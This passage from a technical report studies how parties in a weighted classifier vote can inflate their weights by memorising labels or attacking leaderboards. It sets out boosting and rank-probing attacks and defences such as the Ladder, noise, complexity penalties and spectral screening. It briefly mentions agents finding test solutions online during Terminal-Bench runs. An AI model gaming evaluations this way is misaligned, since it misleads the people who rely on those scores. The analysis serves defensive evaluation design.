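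Guo and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs for a narrower purpose, to catch parties that misreport their weights. The server and each party compute the party's weight in encrypted form, and the party then decrypts it, which gives it a chance to report a higher one. The scheme draws on a proof that an encrypted number is zero, which can expose a false report when applied to the difference between the computed and reported weights. The scheme took about 1.2 times as long to run as existing ones and needed 1.3 times as much communication. It protects the calculation of the weight, but a party that had memorised the benchmark set would still pass the check, because its undeserved weight would have been calculated correctly.

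### How repeated scores leak the labels

The main objection to this defence is that every score reveals some information about the hidden labels. A party that submits only once learns its score too late to use it. But many systems allow repeated submissions, because participants want to know whether their changes helped. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, gives participants the test cases without labels and shows the scores of their predictions on a public leaderboard throughout the competition.

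If a party chooses all k of its classifiers in advance, the largest error in their scores grows only in proportion to √(log k / n). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the guarantee becomes exponentially worse in k, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, and it no longer gives a useful limit on the error once k reaches n.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt demonstrated the problem in *The Ladder* with a "boosting attack" that needs no knowledge of the subject. With two possible labels, it works as follows.

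1. The attacker writes k lists of random labels, with one label for each test case, and submits them all.
2. It records the error that the leaderboard reports for each list.
3. It keeps the lists with an error of 50% or less.
4. For each test case it takes the majority label among the lists it kept, and submits the result.

With 4,000 scoring labels, chance alone moves the error of a random list by about 0.8 percentage points, so the lists the attacker keeps are right on about 50.6% of the scoring cases. Because the lists are independent, a majority vote adds up their small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, the final list has a measured error of about 39%, whereas the best of the 1,000 random lists would have about 47% (own calculations). On cases outside the scoring set, the final list is still no better than chance.

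Blum and Hardt state that, with probability 2/3, the attack reaches a measured error of at most

1/2 − Ω(√(k/n)),

where Ω means "at least some constant times". The proof is in a later paper by Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, and applies when k is no larger than n. Each kept list has an advantage of order 1/√n, and the majority multiplies it by a factor of order √k. The attack also works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was no obstacle.

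Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 test labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which labels these were. As submissions accumulated, the reported error of the final list dropped rapidly, while its error on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

The attack becomes stronger if the attacker reverses the bad lists instead of discarding them. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, used this version on 1,000 scoring labels and raised the measured accuracy from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. At that rate, a coin-flipping party needs about 43 submissions per 100 hidden labels to match the measured error of an honest party with 30% error, or about 65 submissions for the 150 fresh labels calculated above. If the scores are exact, the attacker can learn all 150 labels in 151 submissions by changing one label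 at a time and watching the score (own calculations).

The simplest defence is to score each party once, after the submission deadline, so that the scores arrive too late for a party to use. A party that wants earlier feedback can set aside part of the shared sample and test itself on that. A combiner that reweights the parties every month can collect new labels each time, about 254 for eight parties. If that is too expensive, the combiner has to reuse labels and limit how much each score reveals.

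### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, withholds most of the feedback. It stores each party's lowest published error. When a new submission beats that figure by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old figure, and the party learns only that it has not improved by enough. The best score is enough for a weighted vote, which needs only one submission and one score per party.

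The method works because it leaves a party with little to react to. Call the margin s. An error lies between 0 and 1, so the published figure can fall only about 1/s times, however many submissions the party makes. Its entire history of feedback therefore fits into roughly (1/s) × log(k/s) bits, and this limits how many different classifiers the feedback could have led it to submit. Hoeffding's inequality can cover all of them at once if s²n is larger than that number of bits. Solving for s gives a margin, and an error in the published score, of order

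(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions k now appears only inside a logarithm, but the exponent of 1/3 means that the error bound shrinks more slowly as labels are added. Halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times under the usual square-root rule. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can do better than order √(log(k)/n), even for classifiers that the party fixed in advance, so a gap remains between the Ladder's guarantee and this limit.

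A fixed margin is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also proposed a version that calculates the margin from how much the new submission's errors differ from those of the previous best. They used this version in both their experiments. Under a boosting attack adapted to the Ladder, the scores it reported stayed within the range that chance would produce for k random lists.

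The second experiment replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, which used 3,600 labels to score the public leaderboard and 8,400 to score the final ranking. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant. Participants had hardly overfitted, so the experiment is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants, but the evidence that it resists attackers comes from the simulation.

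### Attacks on the Ladder and noisy scores

The Ladder limits what one account can learn, but a strategic party can open several accounts. Zheng extended the guarantee to M accounts and found that the error grows to order (M log(k)/n)^(1/3), so using eight accounts instead of one doubles it. If a party opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard. A combiner that relies on the Ladder therefore has to know that its parties are separate organisations.

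Even a leaderboard that shows only ranks can reveal every hidden label if the ranks are exact. Zheng describes an attack in which one person uses two accounts, A and B. The attacker submits a random list from A and the same list with one label changed from B. The ranking shows which list is better. The attacker then copies the better list to the account that is behind and changes another label, and that account takes the lead only if the change was correct. By repeating this, the attacker eventually gets every label right. Coarse scores prevent the attack by leaving similar submissions tied, but Zheng estimates that a leaderboard needs about 1,000 labels for a precision of 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

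Zheng also used a single account to break the version of the Ladder with the self-adjusting margin. The attacker submits a list with equal numbers of ones and zeros, then swaps a one with a zero in each later submission. When both changes are correct, the error falls by 2/n, but the margin for two lists this similar is only about 1.4/n, so the Ladder publishes the improvement (own derivation), which a fixed margin would have hidden.

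In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) found a weakness that matters most for small samples. They studied competitions in which participants predict a number, such as a patient's score on a cognitive test. In their "step-forward" attack, the attacker submits one simple model for each feature and notes which one caused the last improvement on the leaderboard. The attacker keeps that model's feature, tries adding each of the others, and repeats the process.

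The test of the attack used simulated data with 1,000 features, none related to the outcome. The scores were mean squared errors, scaled so that always predicting the average gives about 1. After ten rounds, the Ladder reported an error of about 0.4 for a model whose expected error on new data was about 1. However, the leaderboard had only about 40 examples. Ten rounds also take almost 10,000 submissions (own calculations), so a limit on submissions would have stopped the attack early.

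Their remedy, LadderBoot, adds noise by drawing b random samples, with replacement, from the leaderboard examples and publishing the average score over those samples instead of the true score. With b = 10, the attacker could no longer reliably tell which feature had caused an improvement, but with b = 100 or 1,000, too much of the noise averaged out to prevent this. LadderBoot overfitted less than the Ladder in every setting they tried. However, an attacker can average the noise away by submitting the same model many times, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues still recommend rejecting near-identical submissions or limiting their number.

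Noise also has a theoretical advantage. Hardt proved that if a leaderboard's published scores stay close to the measured ones, its worst-case error cannot shrink faster than order n^(−1/3). His randomised version, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to both the comparison and the published score, and achieves order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n neutralised most of the boosting attack. For 10,000 labels that is three percentage points, which participants could probably accept. For 150 labels it is 24 points, more than the difference between an honest party and a coin flip (own calculations). A combiner with so few labels cannot protect them with noise and should use them only once.

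*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes another approach, Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, also called Thresholdout. It compares each classifier's result on the training data, which the party knows, with its result on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, so the party learns almost nothing about the hidden labels. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with noise added. The accuracy guarantee in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) holds as long as the algorithm consults the hidden data for no more than a set number of answers.

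This suits honest parties, whose results on the two sets are similar and so use little of that budget. A memorising classifier does far better on the shared sample than on the hidden one, so the algorithm would expose it at once. But each exposure uses part of the budget, and a party could submit memorising classifiers to exhaust it. In a vote among competitors, each party would need its own budget (own observation).

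### How much overfitting happens in practice

Researchers have disagreed about how common this kind of overfitting is. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited individual Kaggle competitions and discussions on the site's blog and forums as clear evidence of it. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little overfitting. They compared scores on the public leaderboard with scores on the private labels that decided the final ranking. Even among the best submissions, the difference was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

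This is much better evidence than forum discussions, though there was some overfitting. In most of the competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined closely, large differences between public and private scores were more common than chance would predict, especially in the top 10% of submissions. One of the few competitions with a substantial difference had a public test set of only 90 examples. A combiner that reuses 150 fresh labels is closer to that competition than to the typical one, which had a far larger test set.

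Several papers try to explain why the damage is so much smaller than theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that participants submit similar models, which make similar mistakes, so thousands of submissions test far fewer different ideas. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels. In ordinary model tuning, where nobody is competing, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) observed no harmful overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of runs.

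The Kaggle results support reusing hidden labels among parties that are trying to build good models, but they provide little evidence about parties that are trying to gain weight. The random lists of the boosting attack are as dissimilar as lists can be, and the weighted votes considered here have only two labels. The incentives also differ. On Kaggle, a high public score wins no prize because the private labels decide the ranking, so a participant who attacks the leaderboard gains little beyond temporary prestige. In a weighted vote, a higher score gives a party more weight.

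The record is much worse when the test problems themselves are public. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) refers to a growing body of work on contamination, in which test problems end up in the training data of language models, but does not measure contamination. Public test problems also led to the stored answers on ORO's network and the solutions that agents found online during Terminal-Bench runs. Anyone running a combiner with scoring examples from a public benchmark should assume that some parties have already seen the answers.

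Truong and colleagues also show that hidden tests can lose their value even if no answers leak. In their model, an evaluator draws new test tasks at random in every round, and a developer gradually learns which kinds of task tend to appear and specialises in them. They propose continually adding new kinds of task. A weighted vote avoids this problem if the fresh labels come from the same source as the cases the group has to classify, because the combiner wants parties to do well on those cases. If the reserved set is older or narrower than the real cases, a party can gain weight by doing well on a kind of case the group rarely sees.

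## Restricting the classifiers that parties may submit

A combiner that cannot get fresh labels can instead restrict the set of classifiers that parties may submit, called the hypothesis class. If the class is too simple to fit arbitrary labels, it contains no memorising classifier, and a party gains little from knowing every label in the shared sample.

Suppose the combiner accepts only rules that multiply ten features of a case by ten weights, add up the results and vote +1 if the total is positive. Each weight must take one of four permitted values, so there are 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ possible choices of weights, or about a million. These rules can produce at most 2²⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 examples. If the labels were coin flips, the chance that at least one rule matched all 100 would be at most 2⁻⁸⁰ (own calculations).

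Real labels follow patterns, so a rule may match them all because it is good. A classifier with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, so the chance that any permitted rule with a true error of ε or more gets them all right is at most 2²⁰(1−ε)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, a rule with a perfect record therefore has a true error of at most 15.5% if tested on 100 labels, and at most 1.7% if tested on 1,000 (own calculations). Without the restriction, a classifier with a perfect record could have a true error of 50%.

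*Protocols for Learning Classifiers on Distributed Data* (Daumé, Phillips and colleagues, 2012) relies on the same kind of argument. Its parties hold different examples and build a joint classifier with as little communication as possible. The paper judges the result by training error alone, because low training error in a limited class implies low error on new cases. It assumes that the parties follow the protocol, but the argument also holds for dishonest parties if their classifiers belong to the class.

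### A bound for every classifier at once

Most classifiers make some mistakes, so the combiner also needs a limit on how misleading an imperfect score can be. For one classifier that its author fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that measured and true error differ by t or more, in either direction, with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to at least one member of a class H is at most the sum over all members:

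2|H| exp(−2nt²),

where |H| is the number of classifiers in the class. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1−δ, every classifier in the class has a generalisation gap of at most t, a property called uniform convergence. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes this as a property of the sample, meaning that on a "representative" sample every score in the class is close to its true value. The bound then holds however a party chose its classifier, whichever labels it knew and however many versions it tried. The combiner can therefore publish all the labels and scores, and needs no correction for the number of parties.

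For the class of 2²⁰ rules with δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 17.55. With 1,000 labels, the gap between true and measured error is at most 0.094. A useless classifier with 50% true error therefore has a measured error of at least 40.6% and a log-odds weight of at most 0.38, compared with 0.85 for an honest party. In the vote with seven honest parties, it can't overturn any majority, so accuracy stays at 87.4% (own calculations).

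With 100 labelled examples, the gap between measured and true error can reach 0.30. A useless classifier could then have a measured error of 20.4% and get a weight of 1.36, more than an honest party gets. The bound is somewhat pessimistic, but the best of 2²⁰ unrelated guessers would still typically get only about 26 of 100 examples wrong, for a weight of 1.05. Either weight lowers the accuracy of the vote to 80.9%, still far better than the 54.1% under an unrestricted memoriser (own calculations).

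At 220 labels, the useless classifier's maximum weight falls to 0.85. To guarantee that every rule with 30% true error scores better than every rule with 50%, the combiner needs 878 labels, compared with 150 fresh ones for a single party (own calculations). This defence needs a larger sample, but the combiner can reuse it for any number of submissions.

The combiner must choose the class without looking at the sample. If it accepted proposals after looking, a party could propose a class whose only classifier is the party's own table of answers, and the formula would wrongly certify that table.

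### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

If the ten weights can be any real numbers, the class is infinite and the formula above gives no limit. The remedy is to count the ways the class can label a given set of examples. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In an example from Sterkenburg and colleagues, a buyer judges mangoes by colour and softness, using a straight line to separate good from bad. A line can split three well-placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so d = 3.

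Above d points, the number of labellings grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. It is at most (en/d)ᵈ, where e is the base of natural logarithms, so lines can label 100 mangoes in fewer than 750,000 ways (own calculation). Writing m(2n) for the largest number of labellings on 2n examples, the lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* give this bound, with probability at least 1−δ, for all classifiers in the class simultaneously:

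true error ≤ empirical error + √((8/n)(ln m(2n) + ln(4/δ))).

The proof has three steps.

1. Imagine a second sample of n examples. If some classifier's score on the shared sample is far from its true error, its scores on the two samples probably differ too.
2. On the 2n examples together, the class produces at most m(2n) labellings, so the infinite class becomes a finite one.
3. For any one labelling, only chance decides which examples fell into which sample, so a large difference between the two scores is unlikely. Adding up the probabilities over all m(2n) labellings gives the bound.

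The second sample exists only in the proof. *Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning* calls this device the two-sample trick. The argument covers the worst classifier in the class, so it also covers one that a party chose after studying the labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The class of all lookup tables has infinite VC dimension, so uniform convergence fails for it.

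The formula is loose at practical sample sizes. For ten real-valued weights (d = 10), it requires about 19,400 labels to keep the gap below 20 percentage points. But a computer stores each weight as a 32-bit number, so the class is finite, with 2³²⁰ members, and the simpler formula requires only about 2,800 labels. With four values per weight, it requires 220 (own calculations). Any guarantee should therefore be based on the number of classifiers that a party can actually send.

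### Charging for complexity

A strict limit excludes good complex models. It also still gives some weight to a party with a useless classifier, and such a party could enter eight times under different names for a total weight of 3.03, as much as three and a half honest parties (own calculation). The combiner can address both problems by accepting any classifier and calculating its weight from an upper bound on its true error, which is higher for more complex classifiers.

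File size is a convenient measure of complexity. Before drawing the sample, the combiner publishes a program that turns files into classifiers, with a format in which no complete file is the beginning of another. The sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all possible files, where L is a file's length in bits, is then at most 1. This lets the combiner allow each classifier a failure probability of δ2⁻ᴸ and keep the total below δ. Only overly good scores matter here, so the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is enough, and for all classifiers at once

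true error ≤ empirical error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The combiner uses this limit instead of the empirical error in the log-odds formula, and gives the classifier a weight of zero if the limit is 50% or more.

If the labels have no short description, a memorising classifier needs about one bit per label. With L = n, the square root is at least √(ln 2 / 2), or 58.9 percentage points, at every sample size. The memoriser therefore gets no weight however large the sample is, whereas under ordinary log-odds weights the attack grew stronger with more labels. A cleverer encoding does not help, because with 95% probability the limit is valid for every file. The next table shows the effect for δ = 0.05 (own calculations).

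| Classifier | Size in bits | Measured error | Ordinary weight | Weight with charge, 1,000 labels | Weight with charge, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 20 | 30% | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Medium model | 200 | 10% | 2.20 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| Large model | 100,000 | 5% | 2.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Memoriser | one per label | 0% | 7.60 or 9.90 | 0 | 0 |

Consider an example with 1,000 shared labels and five honest, independent parties, one with the medium model and four with simple rules. The vote is right 91.7% of the time under ordinary weights. The charge lowers this to 89.0% because it nearly erases the difference between the parties. If a memoriser joins, accuracy falls to 50% under ordinary weights but stays at 89.0% with the charge (own calculations).

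Adding a few memorised answers to a real model doesn't help either. Identifying one example out of 1,000 takes about ten bits. For the simple rule, those bits raise the penalty by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the example lowers the measured error by only 0.1 points (own calculation).

The penalty can be based on measures other than file length. Structural risk minimisation, for example, orders classes of classifiers by complexity, such as decision trees with at most two, four or eight leaves, and penalises a classifier according to the simplest class that contains it. *Understanding Machine Learning* presents this method and minimum description length as ways for a learner to choose its own model. Using them to set the weights of outside parties is this report's own suggestion.

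PAC-Bayes bounds base the penalty on a prior instead of file length. The prior is a probability distribution over classifiers that the combiner fixes before seeing the data. The party submits a second distribution, and the penalty grows with its distance from the prior. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives a version whose guarantee covers the average error of classifiers drawn from the party's distribution. The combiner would therefore have to draw classifiers at random when it votes, instead of using one fixed model.

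### Large neural networks

Many parties will want to submit neural networks, which are flexible enough to memorise their training labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with random ones. An Inception network with about 1.6 million adjustable weights still learned every training label, but its accuracy on new pictures was 9.8%, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it classified 85.8% of new pictures correctly. Training on the random labels took only a little longer than training on the true ones.

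Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d features. For 1,000 examples with 20 features, 2,020 weights are enough. A large enough class of such networks produces all 2²ⁿ labellings of 2n examples, and the VC formula then allows a gap of more than 300 percentage points (own calculation). Standard techniques against overfitting do not reliably restrict what a network can fit. One of them stopped AlexNet, an older network, from fitting random labels, but Inception fitted them almost perfectly even with such techniques switched on.

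A perfect score does not prove that a classifier has memorised its data either, because large networks often predict well after fitting their training data exactly. Some researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the fitted network, such as its small weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects such properties of individual models to good generalisation. A combiner should not accept small weights as proof that a network was submitted honestly.

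Newer bounds are non-vacuous for some large networks, meaning that they guarantee a lower error than guessing would give. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, certified that a ResNet-50 network had an error of at most 12.4% on CIFAR-10, where its test error was 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the bound was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%.

Their method splits the labelled data into five parts and retrains the network five times, leaving out a different part each time. It then classifies each left-out picture by the labels of the pictures nearest to it in the network's last internal layer. The limit adds up three rates: how often this simple classifier is wrong, how often it disagrees with the retrained network, and how often the retrained network disagrees with the original. For ResNet-50 these were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and allowances for chance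 make up the rest of the limit.

A strategic party could defeat this certificate by putting the table of known labels in its training program. Each retrained network would then reproduce the labels for the part it was supposedly not trained on, so all three rates could be zero while the true error is 50% (own derivation). The theorem assumes a training method chosen independently of the sample, so the combiner would have to supply and run the training program itself. This would in effect hide some labels from the network during training.

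Description-length bounds hold regardless of how the party found its model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied one to a four-billion-parameter language model trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. They started from a public model and counted only the description length of their changes to it, which they compressed heavily. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

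These results required between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training tasks per subject. The reported penalties imply that the compressed changes took up a few thousand bits. With 1,000 shared labels, the penalty for a 3,000-bit file would be 102 percentage points (own calculations), so the method would be useless for a small group of hospitals. The public model must also be older than the shared sample, because if its makers had trained it on the sample, a party could retrieve the labels with a very short file.

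A party could also submit a prompt, a written instruction to a public language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts is finite but so large that standard bounds are useless for small samples unless the prior favours plausible prompts. Language models process text as word fragments called tokens. With a vocabulary of a million tokens, specifying each token takes about 20 bits. One-token prompts therefore already form a class of about 2²⁰, and a ten-token prompt takes about 200 bits, as many as the medium model in the table (own calculations).

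### Certifying a complex model through a simple one

Bazinet and colleagues offer a way to give complex models some credit. Their method pairs the complex model with a simple surrogate whose true error the combiner can limit, and compares the two on new examples without labels. The complex model can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so

true error of the model ≤ true error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

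The party may know every label in the shared sample, but it must not have seen the new examples. A classifier that memorises the sample and guesses at random on the new examples disagrees with any surrogate half the time, so the upper limit on its error is at least 50% and it gets no weight. This method can help when labels arrive late, as when a lender has new loan applications long before it learns who will default.

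On CIFAR-10, the complex model had a test error of 5.8%. The limit was 35.1% with a heavily compressed surrogate and 28.1% with a PAC-Bayes surrogate. Bazinet and colleagues first trained each surrogate on part of the labelled data, then used the rest to calculate its limit. A party that knew all the labels could fit them during that training, so the combiner would have to do the training itself.

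The best limit, 17.4%, came from a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the remainder. A combiner could train such a surrogate itself, but the method would then penalise a party for being better than the combiner, even though the system invites outside parties because they know more. If the surrogate has 15% error and the party's model has 5%, the two must disagree on at least 10% of cases, so the limit is at least 25% (own derivation).

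### What honest parties lose

A restriction can exclude the best classifiers along with the memorising ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Estimation error comes from choosing the wrong classifier within the permitted class, and approximation error is the error of the best classifier in that class. A simpler class reduces estimation error but may raise approximation error. Theory can bound estimation error for any source of data, but choosing a class with low approximation error requires knowledge of the subject.

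Suppose the restriction raises each honest party's error from 30% to 35%. The vote of seven honest parties is then right 80.0% of the time instead of 87.4%. With 1,000 shared labels, an unrestricted memoriser would reduce accuracy to 50%, while one limited to the class of 2²⁰ rules could not change the result. The restriction is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeds about 20% (own calculations).

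How much accuracy is lost under a tight limit depends heavily on the task. The compressed language models of Zhu and colleagues kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the models they imitated. In the image experiments of Bazinet and colleagues, the compressed surrogate's test error was 15.0%, more than twice that of the full model. Parties with a few dozen columns of patient data may lose little, but those working with images could lose most of their advantage.

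### Checking that a submission belongs to the class

A party that wants to memorise will not respect the restriction, so the combiner has to enforce it. If the party submits a file and the combiner runs it with the published program, the combiner only needs to check the file's size. The program must have no access to the internet or to the party's computers, because otherwise a tiny file could fetch a table of answers.

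Private features can let a party get around limits on its classifier. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, even if the grocery store insisted on a linear rule with very few weights, the IT company could invent a "feature" equal to each customer's known label. A rule with a single weight would then memorise the sample (own observation). Limits on the rule therefore work only if the combiner also controls the features, for example by requiring every party to fix them before receiving the labels.

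When parties build a classifier together over several rounds, the combiner can count the bits they exchange. Filmus, Mehalel and Moran (2022), in *A Resilient Distributed Boosting Algorithm*, explain that the messages determine the final classifier, so their total length limits the classifier's description length and therefore its generalisation gap. Their protocol exchanges few bits only if some rule in the class gets very few examples wrong, which rules out problems where honest parties have 30% error. The protocol of Zhou and colleagues sends a score for every example at each turn. At 32 bits per score, 1,000 examples take 32,000 bits per turn, far too many for a useful guarantee (own calculation).

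### Errors on a chosen group

All these bounds, like fresh labels, limit only average error, so a party can still target a small group of cases. Göring and colleagues warn that their certificate does not cover fairness, robustness or the overall safety of a system.

Complexity penalties hardly discourage a party from adding a short harmful instruction to its classifier. Suppose a party adds a 20-bit instruction to the medium model, making it give the wrong answer for one firm. With 1,000 shared labels, the party's weight falls from 0.55 to 0.46, which is still slightly more than that of an honest party with a simple rule (own calculation). The instruction is short because it names a group instead of storing individual answers.

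## Screening submitted classifiers statistically

A combiner can compare the classifiers' answers even if it has no fresh labels and no control over the kind of classifier the parties use. Screening applies a statistical test to remove or down-weight suspicious classifiers before merging. It needs only new, unlabelled cases, which every combiner has because its purpose is to classify them.

Screening works because a memorising classifier behaves differently outside the shared sample. Two honest, independent parties with 30% error agree on 58% of new cases, which is more than the 50% expected by chance because both predict the same truth. A party that memorises the shared sample and flips coins on new cases agrees with each of them on 70% of the shared sample, where it returns the true labels, but on only 50% of new cases (own calculations). The combiner can therefore detect, without labels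 for the new cases, that the best-scoring party's predictions on them are unrelated to all the others.

### The spectral method

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* uses this kind of agreement to rank parties by accuracy. It measures agreement by the covariance of two parties' votes, which is the average product of the votes minus the product of their averages. With votes written as +1 and −1, the covariance is zero when the votes are unrelated and positive when the parties agree more often than expected by chance.

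Suppose that both labels are equally common and that each party is as accurate on one label as on the other. Multiplying a party's vote by the true label gives +1 when the party is right and −1 when it is wrong, so the result averages 2p − 1, where p is the party's accuracy. Multiplying both parties' votes by the true label leaves their product unchanged, because the label squared is 1. If the two parties err independently, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so

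covariance of parties i and j = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

The paper proves a general version in which p is the balanced accuracy, the average of a party's accuracies on positive and negative cases. The right-hand side also gains a factor of 1 − b², where b is the difference between the shares of the two labels.

The combiner can arrange these covariances in a matrix with one row and one column per party. Each entry off the diagonal is the row party's value of 2p − 1 times the column party's. A matrix whose entries all follow this pattern has rank one, and its leading eigenvector, the direction in which it stretches vectors most, is proportional to the list of the parties' values. The method recovers this list as follows.

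1. The combiner runs every classifier on the same new cases and records the votes.
2. It calculates the covariance of each pair of parties.
3. It replaces the diagonal entries. These hold each party's covariance with itself, which says nothing about accuracy. The new values continue the multiplication table, and the combiner finds them by taking logarithms of the other entries, which turns the products into sums, and solving the resulting linear equations.
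4. It calculates the leading eigenvector of the completed matrix.
5. It chooses the sign of the eigenvector. Reversing every sign would fit the matrix equally well, so the combiner has to assume something more, for example that most parties do better than chance.
6. It multiplies each party's vote by that party's entry in the eigenvector and adds up the results.

The paper calls the resulting vote the Spectral Meta-Learner. Its weights are proportional to 2p − 1, a straight-line approximation to log-odds weights that is accurate near p = 50%. They rise more slowly than log-odds weights and stay finite even for a party that is always right. In the earlier example of one party with 10% error and four with 40%, the vote is right 89.5% of the time with these weights and 90% with log-odds weights (own calculation).

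The eigenvector gives only the parties' relative accuracies. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extended the approach to estimate the accuracies themselves, using covariances among triples of parties as well as pairs. A combiner could put those estimates into the log-odds formula.

### An example with a memorising party

Suppose party A has a 10% error rate, B and C have 30% each, and D has memorised the shared sample and labels all other cases by coin flip. If p is accuracy on new cases, 2p − 1 is 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and C, and 0 for D. The covariances on new cases are as follows (own calculations).

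| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| B | 0.32 | 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of these entries are enough to recover A's accuracy. A's covariance with B times its covariance with C, divided by the covariance of B and C, is 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64. This is the square of A's number, so A's number is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The calculation needs at least three parties that do better than chance, because two parties give only one product, which can't be separated into its two factors.

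On the shared sample, D is always right and its number is 1. Its covariances with A, B and C are then 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The matrix still has rank one, so it looks regular, and D ranks first (own calculations).

| Party | True error | Eigenvector entry, new cases | Eigenvector entry, shared sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| B | 30% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| C | 30% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| D | 50% | 0 | 0.71 |

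The test therefore works only on cases whose labels no party knows. The safest choice is the batch that the combiner is about to classify. A party cannot then behave well during the test and badly afterwards, because the test and the vote use the same answers.

The published procedure skips pairs whose covariance is too close to zero, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. It therefore skips all of D's pairs, so the equations do not determine D's diagonal entry, and a poorly chosen default value could rank D highest. The combiner should give such a party a weight of zero directly (own observation).

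With seven honest parties at 30% error and one memorising party, the combiner can calculate each party's average covariance with the other seven. It then needs about 150 unlabelled cases to tell the memorising party from an honest one with a 5% risk of error in each direction. By the same approximation, a test on fresh labels needs about 70 cases. If 90% of the cases have the same label, the covariance of two honest parties shrinks from 0.16 to 0.06, and testing a single pair takes about seven times as many cases (own calculations).

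A party that combines a real model with a table of known labels rightly passes the test, because its votes on new cases are as good as anyone's. If the combiner uses the test only to exclude parties that fail, and takes the other weights from the shared sample, this party keeps its weight of 5.29 and the vote is right 72.5% of the time, the same as without screening. If the combiner takes all the weights from the eigenvector, all eight parties get equal weight and accuracy returns to 87.4% (own calculations).

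In the paper's simulations, 100 independent classifiers with balanced accuracies between 30% and 80% voted on 600 cases. The most accurate classifier had the largest eigenvector entry in at least 80% of runs, and its entry was among the five largest in more than 99%. The paper also tested the method on 17 real datasets with 33 standard learning algorithms. On datasets where the algorithms' errors were roughly independent, the leading eigenvalue, which measures how much of the matrix the leading eigenvector explains, made up more than 80% of the total. On several other datasets, where many algorithms did little better than guessing, the first two eigenvalues averaged 51.4% and 15.0% of the total.

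### When a colluding group wins

In the same paper, a cartel is a colluding group whose members agree with one another because they share a target labelling. Their agreement changes the off-diagonal entries from one multiplication table to the sum of two, so the matrix has rank two. The paper conjectures that k separate cartels would produce rank k + 1.

If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, the matrix splits into an honest block and a cartel block. With equally common labels, the honest block's eigenvalue is the sum of (2p − 1)² over the honest parties. The cartel block's eigenvalue is the same sum over its members, with p replaced by the rate at which a member matches the cartel's target. Given enough cases, the method gives all the weight to the block with the larger eigenvalue, because the leading eigenvector is zero outside that block (own derivation).

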